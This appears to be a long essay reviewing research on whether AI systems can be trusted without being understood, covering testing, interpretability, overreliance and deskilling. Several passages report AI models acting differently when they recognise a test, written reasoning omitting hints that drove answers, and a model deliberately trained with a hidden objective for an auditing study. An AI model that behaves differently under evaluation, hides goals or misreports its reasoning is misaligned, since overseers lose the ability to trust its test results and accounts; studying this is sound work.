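A chatbot has a long history of use, though much of it involves versions that the company has since replaced. Specialists can judge its answers on their own subjects. Verification hardly applies, because nobody has written down equations that a correct answer about ibuprofen must satisfy. Robustness analysis helps less with chatbots than with models of epidemics, because chatbots from different companies often make the same mistakes. Durán and Formanek expected their account to extend to other uses of computers only where the right methods of checking exist, and the method available for a chatbot is mostly validation.

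### Whether people explain themselves any better

Critics of opaque machines may also be demanding more explanation from them than they do from people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, accuse these critics of a double standard. A judge who refuses bail gives a few sentences of reasons and isn't asked to explain what happened in her brain. Yet a House of Lords committee said in 2018 that no AI system should have a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind that people give each other, which names the one or two considerations that mattered most.

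People's explanations of their own choices may not be true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected them, virtually all denied it.

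In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, here Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as their mothers using Tide. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by guessing what would plausibly have caused it. As evidence, they note that people who only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants.

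They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than their subjects'. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A recent philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking study provides no evidence about whether introspection is trustworthy, because a person may observe her decision accurately without observing what caused it. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a defendant who wants to know what caused the judge's decision.

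People seem not to realise how little they understand one another. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that human minds are opaque but still wants more transparency from machines. He says human opacity is stable and much the same from person to person because everyone's brain evolved slowly in similar surroundings. AI systems change fast, and developers train them on different data for different goals. People have learned to look for the ways a prejudiced loan officer discriminates, but an AI system may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. His extreme example is a machine that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips,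 something no human official would do. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

Hill's reply is convincing, but it supports more testing at least as well as it supports explanation. Like a licensing exam for chatbots, the tests would have to cover mistakes that no human would make, which examiners would have to anticipate.

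### What a record leaves out

Test results often fail to predict how an AI system will do on other problems, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. A person who has one skill usually has similar ones, but an AI system can do superbly on one problem and fail on another that looks almost the same. Researchers at Apple took simple word problems and added irrelevant details. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, and a child who can do the sum knows that the smaller kiwis still count. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse with such details added. Current models are much better at mathematics and may no longer make this mistake, but that would not show which other problems they will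 get wrong.

Mitchell gives several reasons why a high test score can mislead. A model may have seen the questions before. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. In 2018, researchers reported that a neural network was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Doctors had tended to put rulers next to the malignant ones. Testing the network on more photographs from the same clinics would not have exposed the fault, but anyone who knew it was responding to rulers would have known not to trust it elsewhere.

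Unlike a medicine, a language model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that a situation looked like a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. A good test result may therefore reflect how a model behaves when it seems to be in a test.

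Showing that errors are rare also takes a lot of testing. Under a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about painkillers less than once in 10,000 answers, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 consecutive answers without any dangerous advice. The questions must also resemble those that patients ask. The tester has to start again with each new version, so Wood and Rebera's point that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it applies to testing as well as inspection.

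Understanding has gaps too, as aspirin shows. Around 1980, after some eighty years of use, American researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the brain and liver in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Pharmacologists had worked out how aspirin relieves pain about ten years earlier, but this did not reveal the danger. Many children became ill before doctors discovered it through better records, by comparing those who had the syndrome with others who had caught the same infections but not developed it.

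### What it is worth to know where a system fails

An invented example shows why the location of errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a system is right in 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and one case in ten is unfamiliar. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915,

or 91.5%. Out of 1,000 cases, it gets 45 of the 900 familiar ones wrong and 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar tenth therefore yields 40 of the 85 errors, or about 47%.

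A human expert who is right 85% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar cases would be less accurate overall than the system, so a hospital that looks only at the averages would never consult her. But if the hospital can recognise the unfamiliar cases and send them to her, it will do better than either could alone. If it sends her the same number of cases at random, it will do worse than the system would alone, because the system handles most of them better than she does.

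| Arrangement, per 1,000 cases | Cases the expert sees | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0 | 85 |
| Expert alone | 1,000 | 150 |
| Expert sees 100 cases picked at random | 100 | 91.5 |
| Expert sees the 100 unfamiliar cases | 100 | 60 |
| Expert sees what an imperfect warning picks out | 125 | 69.5 |

The imperfect warning in the last row flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar cases, along with 45 familiar ones. It still removes more than half of the errors that a perfect warning would. The expert gains 25 percentage points on each unfamiliar case flagged and loses 10 on each familiar one, so in this example a warning is worth having if more than two in seven of the flagged cases are unfamiliar.

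The boundary also matters when the mix of cases changes. If a new disease makes three cases in ten unfamiliar, the system's accuracy drops to 84.5%, slightly below the expert's, even though the system is the same. A hospital that knows only the old figure of 91.5% would have no reason to call her.

Testers can find where a system becomes less accurate without fully understanding it, by sorting their cases by age, disease or hospital and comparing the results. But they can sort only by features they have thought of, and before 2018 few people would have sorted photographs of skin by whether they contained a ruler.

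### Whether users notice wrong answers

Errors would matter less if people caught them themselves. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, argue that someone can responsibly rely on a device without thinking about it, as long as she is in a position to notice when it stops being reliable. They imagine Saira, a blind woman whose earpiece names the objects in front of her. When it fails to name the table in her kitchen, she realises the earpiece is faulty because she already knows the table is there. In an unfamiliar house, she would not have detected the fault before walking into the table.

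In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School tested how often people notice a chatbot's wrong answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants attempted a total of 9,593 puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

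Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half the puzzles. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without the chatbot when its answers were right, and about 15 points lower when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave describe this as "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. It was more common among people who trusted AI more, got less enjoyment from thinking, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

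In the third experiment, the researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them how they were doing. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. So carelessness explains part of the problem, but even people with money at stake accepted most of the wrong answers. They could have checked those answers with a minute's arithmetic, while the kidney patient has no such check.

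The word "surrender" makes these results sound worse than they are. If the gains and losses in the first experiment held generally, a chatbot would improve people's average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time, and most chatbots are right about such puzzles far more often. Participants who had found ChatGPT dependable before had some reason to believe it. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge also mentions that the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. But they suggest that users are poor at spotting errors without a warning. If people rejected only a fifth of the invented system's wrong answers, they would accept 32 of its 40 errors in unfamiliar cases.

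Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI system. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people right and wrong answers from a language model, with or without an explanation. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

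Two years earlier, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that explanations can help, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with the help of an AI system that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the suggestion much easier than solving the maze. When an explanation made checking no easier, people tended not to check. A highlighted path through a maze is easy to trace, but a patient can't check a fluent paragraph about kidney function unless it sends her to a source she already has reason to trust, such as the leaflet that comes with her medicine.

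### How far researchers can see inside

If users cannot find the boundary, specialists might find it for them by studying the model itself. They can already do this for some narrow questions, by identifying concepts inside a model and sometimes tracing how those concepts combine to produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had similarly explained their choice of stockings by giving a plausible account of how people usually make such choices.

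The method gave Lindsey's team a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what happened in the model. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, the technique behind many of the concepts researchers have identified, were worse than a much simpler statistical method at detecting harmful requests. The team then made the technique a lower priority. This was a setback for only one tool, and the simpler method also reads a model's internal activity, but it suggests that finding millions of concepts inside a model is not enough to know when the model will fail.

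The intermediate steps that many recent models write out before answering can omit what caused the answer, which limits their use as an easier way to understand a model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

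A model's written reasoning is probably a more dependable guide to how it reached its answer when the problem is hard. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* distinguishes tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its steps from easier ones, such as spotting an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, where it writes an explanation only because training has made this a habit. When the model needs the steps, they have to contain its reasoning, as with a long calculation on paper. The habit of explaining easier answers may disappear with the next round of training, and future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read as text.

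In 2026, interpretability can answer particular questions about particular models, but it cannot certify that a chatbot's advice about kidneys is sound. Like test results, its findings may not hold after a model is updated. Most of these measurements come from models that companies have since replaced, and researchers would have to repeat them to learn whether newer models describe their own reasoning more faithfully.

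### What would settle the question

The most direct experiment would give two teams the same model. One team could only question it, while the other could also examine its internals. Each team would then predict which of several thousand new cases the model would get wrong, including some of a kind neither team had seen. If the second team did no better, tested reliability could replace understanding for that model and those kinds of cases. If it did much better on the unseen kinds, examining the internals would have revealed limits to the model's reliability that the tests had missed.

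*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was odd about it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result does not show how much looking inside the model helped them. The researchers had also planted a single fault, whereas a real model may have many small ones or none that matter.

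Hospitals could provide another kind of evidence by using fixed versions of AI systems for single, licensed tasks and publishing every serious error. Within some years, it would be clear whether the errors came at the rates, and in the kinds of case, that testing had predicted. If London is right, they mostly would. It would count against his position if the worst errors kept coming from something like the ruler, which nobody had thought to test but an inspector could have seen.

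Much depends on how a system behaves when nobody is checking it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, advises against opaque algorithms that act autonomously but does not extend this to all medical AI that lacks explanations. A program that reads mammograms, for example, can be tested because it receives one kind of image, its supplier can leave it unchanged, and biopsies and later scans reveal many of its mistakes within a few years. Nobody can design a comparable test for a general-purpose chatbot without knowing what people will ask it in the future.

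## Does AI weaken users' own abilities more than earlier tools did?

Dennett warned that people lose skills they stop using, and researchers have since begun to test whether this happens with AI. They usually let people work with an AI system, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with that of people who never had it. This comparison measures ability, so it detects deskilling better than it detects psychological dependence, which concerns what people feel able and willing to do. A few studies also record how often people give up, which comes closer to measuring psychological dependence.

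### Fractions and reading without the chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that gave some people AI help and then removed it. The participants were 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first experiment, 354 people attempted 15 fraction problems, and one group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had had access to AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

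Some of that 17-point gap probably arose because the comparison group lost many of its weakest members to exclusions. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to limit the study to people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from GPT-5 and stay in. Exclusions, including those for failing an attention check, removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%) and 43 of the 163 in the comparison group (26%).

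The second experiment corrected for this. All 667 participants first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers used only these and an attention check to decide whom to exclude. They removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. This time the comparison group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, so both groups had something taken away before the test. The gap shrank, with the AI group at 71% and the comparison group at 77%. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the comparison group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

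In the third experiment, 201 people read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the comparison group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the other group, where any answer that took less than five seconds counted as skipped. This is better evidence that AI reduces persistence, but only 168 people remained after exclusions, and a single preliminary question could not show whether the groups were equally good readers at the start.

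Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they are capable of. Practice is a simpler explanation for the fraction results. The comparison group had just worked through about a dozen problems, and one of the three test problems was identical to an earlier one, which would have favored people who had worked it out over those who had copied the answer. The test also came immediately afterward, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

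After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used the AI. On the test, those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had not used the AI solved 89%. Asking for answers may have lowered scores, but people chose how to use GPT-5, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems, but those problems did not test whether people would persevere with hard ones.

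Such comparisons can be misleading. The 37 people who ignored the AI had practised without help, like the comparison group, but scored 12 points higher. Ignoring the AI could not have made them better at fractions, so the gap must come from existing differences between the groups or from luck. The same could be true of the people who asked the AI for answers, who scored 12 points below the comparison group.

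Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning how each person uses the AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found six experiments that did this in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, for example by giving some learners a version that withheld answers. In four of the six, learners steered away from letting the AI do the work scored higher afterwards, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. (A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift an average student above about 58% of the comparison group.) The other two found no benefit. So the way people use AI seems to matter, though Liu's comparison cannot show how much.

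### Learning something new with AI

The best-known of the six took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 students, split into three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. The students came from about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, one with a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice, and one without AI. All three groups then took a test without AI.

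KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more and did about as well on the test as those without AI. These figures are relative differences, not percentage points. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, even high achievers, thought they had learned more than they had.

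The tutoring chatbot not only withheld answers but also had the correct solutions, which the researchers gave it, while the ordinary one got about half the problems wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That might help students who read its explanations, but it would also make copying more tempting.

Adults can learn less with AI too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to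 Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group. Four people who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked questions about the code scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own methods, the scores may partly reflect how keen they were to learn.

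*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar gap among 55 students. Students who used AI scored higher on the task (89% against 69%) but remembered less of the content (41% against 53%). Two days later, the memory scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten very little, so the AI group had learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Everyone could use the web and the college library, and half could also use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without any of these resources, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference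 could be due to chance. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the 7.2-point gain. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

The instructions may help explain why the programmers learned less and the undergraduates learned more. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, which gave them good reason to let the AI do the work. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct answer. Because these students expected a test, they had a reason to ask the AI for explanations. Even among the undergraduates, the few who had AI write for them produced highly rated essays in the first session but lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without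 it.

AI can also reduce learning by getting students through their work sooner, even if they learn just as much per minute. Contractor and Reyes's students all had the same time limit, and most used all of it. But Contractor and Reyes report that in a study of Chinese secondary school students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), the students whose exam scores suffered from AI were mostly those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters, likewise reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. That study did not assign anyone to use AI, so it relies on comparing problems that are easier or harder to hand to a chatbot.

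### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

These students and programmers were still learning the skill, so they hadn't lost it. To show that AI makes people lose a skill, researchers have to measure people who already have it, let them use AI, measure them again, and compare them with similar people who didn't use AI. Failing to learn a skill is harder for the person to notice than losing one. A doctor who misses growths she used to find might remember being better at finding them, but a trainee who never learned how has no earlier ability to compare with.

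The most widely cited evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

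A fall of six percentage points could mean missed cancers. But the study had no group of doctors who carried on without AI, and the patients, the season or the workload may have changed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of five millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. Allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant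 change from the first phase to the last in either group.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31% (plausible range 11% to 47%). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7% (plausible range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise). If adenomas and larger polyps are comparable, a fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both results. Neither study could reliably detect a small loss.

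The Norwegian trial also had no group that never used AI. This matters most for the less experienced doctors, who might have improved more without the software over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases. Three of them also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging about trainees. Doctors who had learned with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study covered only six doctors.

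Results from other kinds of work are mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that adults did worse after losing access to AI, and found that those with less education kept a modest part of their gains. But participants only answered questions about the task they had just finished, so the study did not test whether they could do a new one.

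Few studies have followed people for longer. Rani and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims with an AI over four weeks. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the AI improved people's judgements while they were using it, but their accuracy on new claims right after using it fell from week to week. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group. People who judged claims alone for a month might also have become less accurate because they grew bored and careless.

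Even a real loss of skill may not be worth preventing. Most people today can't find a square root by hand, but they rarely need to. A doctor's ability to find adenomas unaided is worth keeping as long as some patients have colonoscopies without AI or someone has to notice when the software is wrong. Testing people without the AI can measure how far a skill has declined, but whether the skill is worth keeping depends on what people need it for.

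### Calculators, satnavs, search engines and autopilots

Older tools have had mixed effects on skills. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) pooled 79 research reports on calculators in schools and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average students often improved. The exception was fourth grade, where prolonged use seemed to harm basic skills. Aimee Ellington (2003) pooled 54 further studies and also found that calculators did not hinder students' mathematical skills.

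In many of these studies, students learned with calculators and were then tested without them, much as Bastani and colleagues did with AI. The ordinary chatbot did harm and the calculators did not, but this may be partly because the tools were used differently. Calculators were part of ordinary lessons, and teachers could decide what students used them for, whereas the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot decided for themselves. The chatbot version that included teachers' advice is a closer match, and it did no measurable harm either. A basic calculator also leaves students to work out which calculation to do, while a chatbot can do the whole problem.

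Satellite navigation seems to have harmed users' abilities more, though the evidence is thinner. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk through a city with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after someone had shown them the route. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than the others, and they drew less accurate maps than people who had been shown the way. Like the AI studies of learning, this study mostly shows that people learned less while using the tool, rather than that they lost an ability they already had.

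Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) looked for a lasting loss of ability among GPS users. Among 50 regular drivers, those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested only 13 of them three years later, a very small sample, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. Heavy users did not report a poorer sense of direction to begin with, which makes it less likely that they used GPS more because they were already bad at navigating.

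Pilots provide the best evidence that experts lose skills to automation. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice because they make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual control had held up fairly well, even though they rarely flew by hand. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If the same is true of AI, people may lose the judgement they need to supervise a system before they lose the routine skills it took over.

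Search engines became known for weakening memory after a 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one of their experiments, people typed trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save what they typed remembered less of it than those who believed it would erase it. Another experiment suggested that hard questions make people think of computers, but a 2018 project that repeated 21 social science experiments failed to reproduce that result. Dannielle Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) reproduced the effect of saving, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save the information. Their result suggests that people make less effort to remember what they can look up, which is often sensible, but it does not show that their memory has become worse.

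### AI compared with other help

Most removal tests compare AI with no help at all, so they cannot show that AI is worse than another tool. In Liu's experiments with fractions, GPT-5 had the solutions in advance, gave them to anyone who asked, and could also explain them. A printed answer book might have produced the same gap of six percentage points.

Comparing effect sizes across separate studies does not solve this. The loss was 0.20 standard deviations in Liu's second experiment and 0.74 among Shen and Tamkin's programmers. But Liu and colleagues tested adults on arithmetic they had learned at school, while Shen and Tamkin tested programmers on a library that was new to them, so the difference may have more to do with the tasks than with AI. Comparing either result with a pooled figure for calculators would be even less informative, because that figure comes mostly from whole school courses.

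A few studies compare AI with an older tool. The most famous is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine, or neither, while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. Signals from different parts of the brain were most closely coordinated in people who wrote unaided and least coordinated in those who used ChatGPT, with the search group in between. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

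The study does not show that chatbots damage the brain, although newspapers presented it as evidence that they do. Measuring people while they use ChatGPT cannot show that their abilities have weakened, just as measuring people's legs while they ride a lift cannot show that their legs have weakened. A fourth session came closer to testing this, because people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Only nine of them took part, and they were writing unaided for the first time in the study. The people who had started without tools had already done so three times, so a difference in practice could explain the results. Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?* adds that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that Kosmyna and colleagues warned that the study was small and its findings might not apply to other tasks.

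In an earlier comparison, which Refractor also describes, Matthias Stadler of LMU Munich asked 91 students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen, half with Google and half with ChatGPT, and then write an explanation without notes. The ChatGPT users found the task very easy but gave "surprisingly bad answers". In seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) found that those who learned about a topic from an AI summary wrote shorter and less original advice about it than those who followed ordinary search results.

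These studies suggest that AI can leave people with shallower knowledge than a search engine does. But the students in Contractor and Reyes's study learned more with AI and the web than with the web alone. They had to study for a fixed time and had an incentive to learn, so the disadvantage of AI may come mostly from people stopping sooner when they use it. All of these studies measured what people learned about a single topic, not whether they lost a skill.

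AI has done well against human teaching in the short term. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which undergraduates learned more physics from a carefully designed AI tutor than from classes built around active participation. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hints. But neither experiment compared an AI that gives answers on request with a person who does the same.

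### An experiment that could tell

To find out whether AI weakens skills more than other help does, researchers could have people practise with different kinds of help, then take the help away and give them all the same test. They could use word problems with fractions, because tools differ in how much of the work they do on these. For example, if a tank is five-sixths full and loses a quarter of its contents, how full is it now? A calculator can multiply 5/6 by 3/4 to get 5/8, but the learner has to realise that this is the right calculation. Researchers could mark the choice of calculation separately from the arithmetic, to see which part of the skill each tool affects.

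| Help during practice | What it can do for the learner | What the learner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Choose the sum and do it |
| Calculator | The arithmetic | Choose the sum |
| Answer book | Give the final answer | Nothing, unless she tries the problem first |
| Human tutor | Explain, or give the answer if asked | Ask, and perhaps face a tutor who thinks she asks too often |
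| AI system | Explain, or give the answer if asked | Ask |

Participants would first take a test with enough hard questions to show who was already good at fractions. The researchers would assign them to groups at random, give every group the same time and the same reward for learning, and analyze everyone's results by original group, whether or not they used the help. The final test would contain no repeated problems, and participants would take one version the next day, another a week later and a third after three months.

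If people did equally badly after using the answer book and the AI system, the harm would come from having answers available, and AI would be no worse than the answer books schools have long had. If they did worse after using AI than after using either the answer book or a human tutor who gives answers on request, AI would do some harm of its own. If they did worse after using AI than after using the tutor, but no worse than after using the answer book, the likely reason would be that people are embarrassed to keep asking a person for answers.

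The experiment could also separate psychological dependence from lost ability. Before the final test, participants would predict how many problems they could solve alone. During the test, they could give up part of their reward to get their help back. If former AI users predicted lower scores than equally able people in the other groups, or gave up more of their reward for help they did not need, they would be psychologically dependent in a way that a skill test alone cannot detect.

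Such a study would need to be large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people for a good chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting a loss as large as the one in Liu's second experiment, 0.20 standard deviations, would take about 400 people per group, or 2,000 across five groups. The difference between AI and an answer book might well be half that size, which would take 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 in total.

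Such an experiment would compare the tools on one kind of task, but AI might still do more harm in ordinary life because people can use it for many kinds. A student who uses a calculator can miss out on practice in arithmetic, but a chatbot can also write her history essay and translate her French. Small losses in each subject could add up to a larger loss than any older tool has caused. To measure the total, researchers would have to follow students for a year or more and test them in several subjects.

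Keeping a comparison group away from AI for that long would be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, the researchers gave stricter warnings, and about a quarter still did.

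## Do people become attached to AI in ways they do not to other tools?

Psychologists mostly use questionnaires to study how lost people feel without AI, because tests of how well people perform without it do not show this. A few researchers have also run month-long trials, and AI companies have unintentionally provided evidence by withdrawing chatbots that people had grown fond of.

### Measuring dependence with a questionnaire

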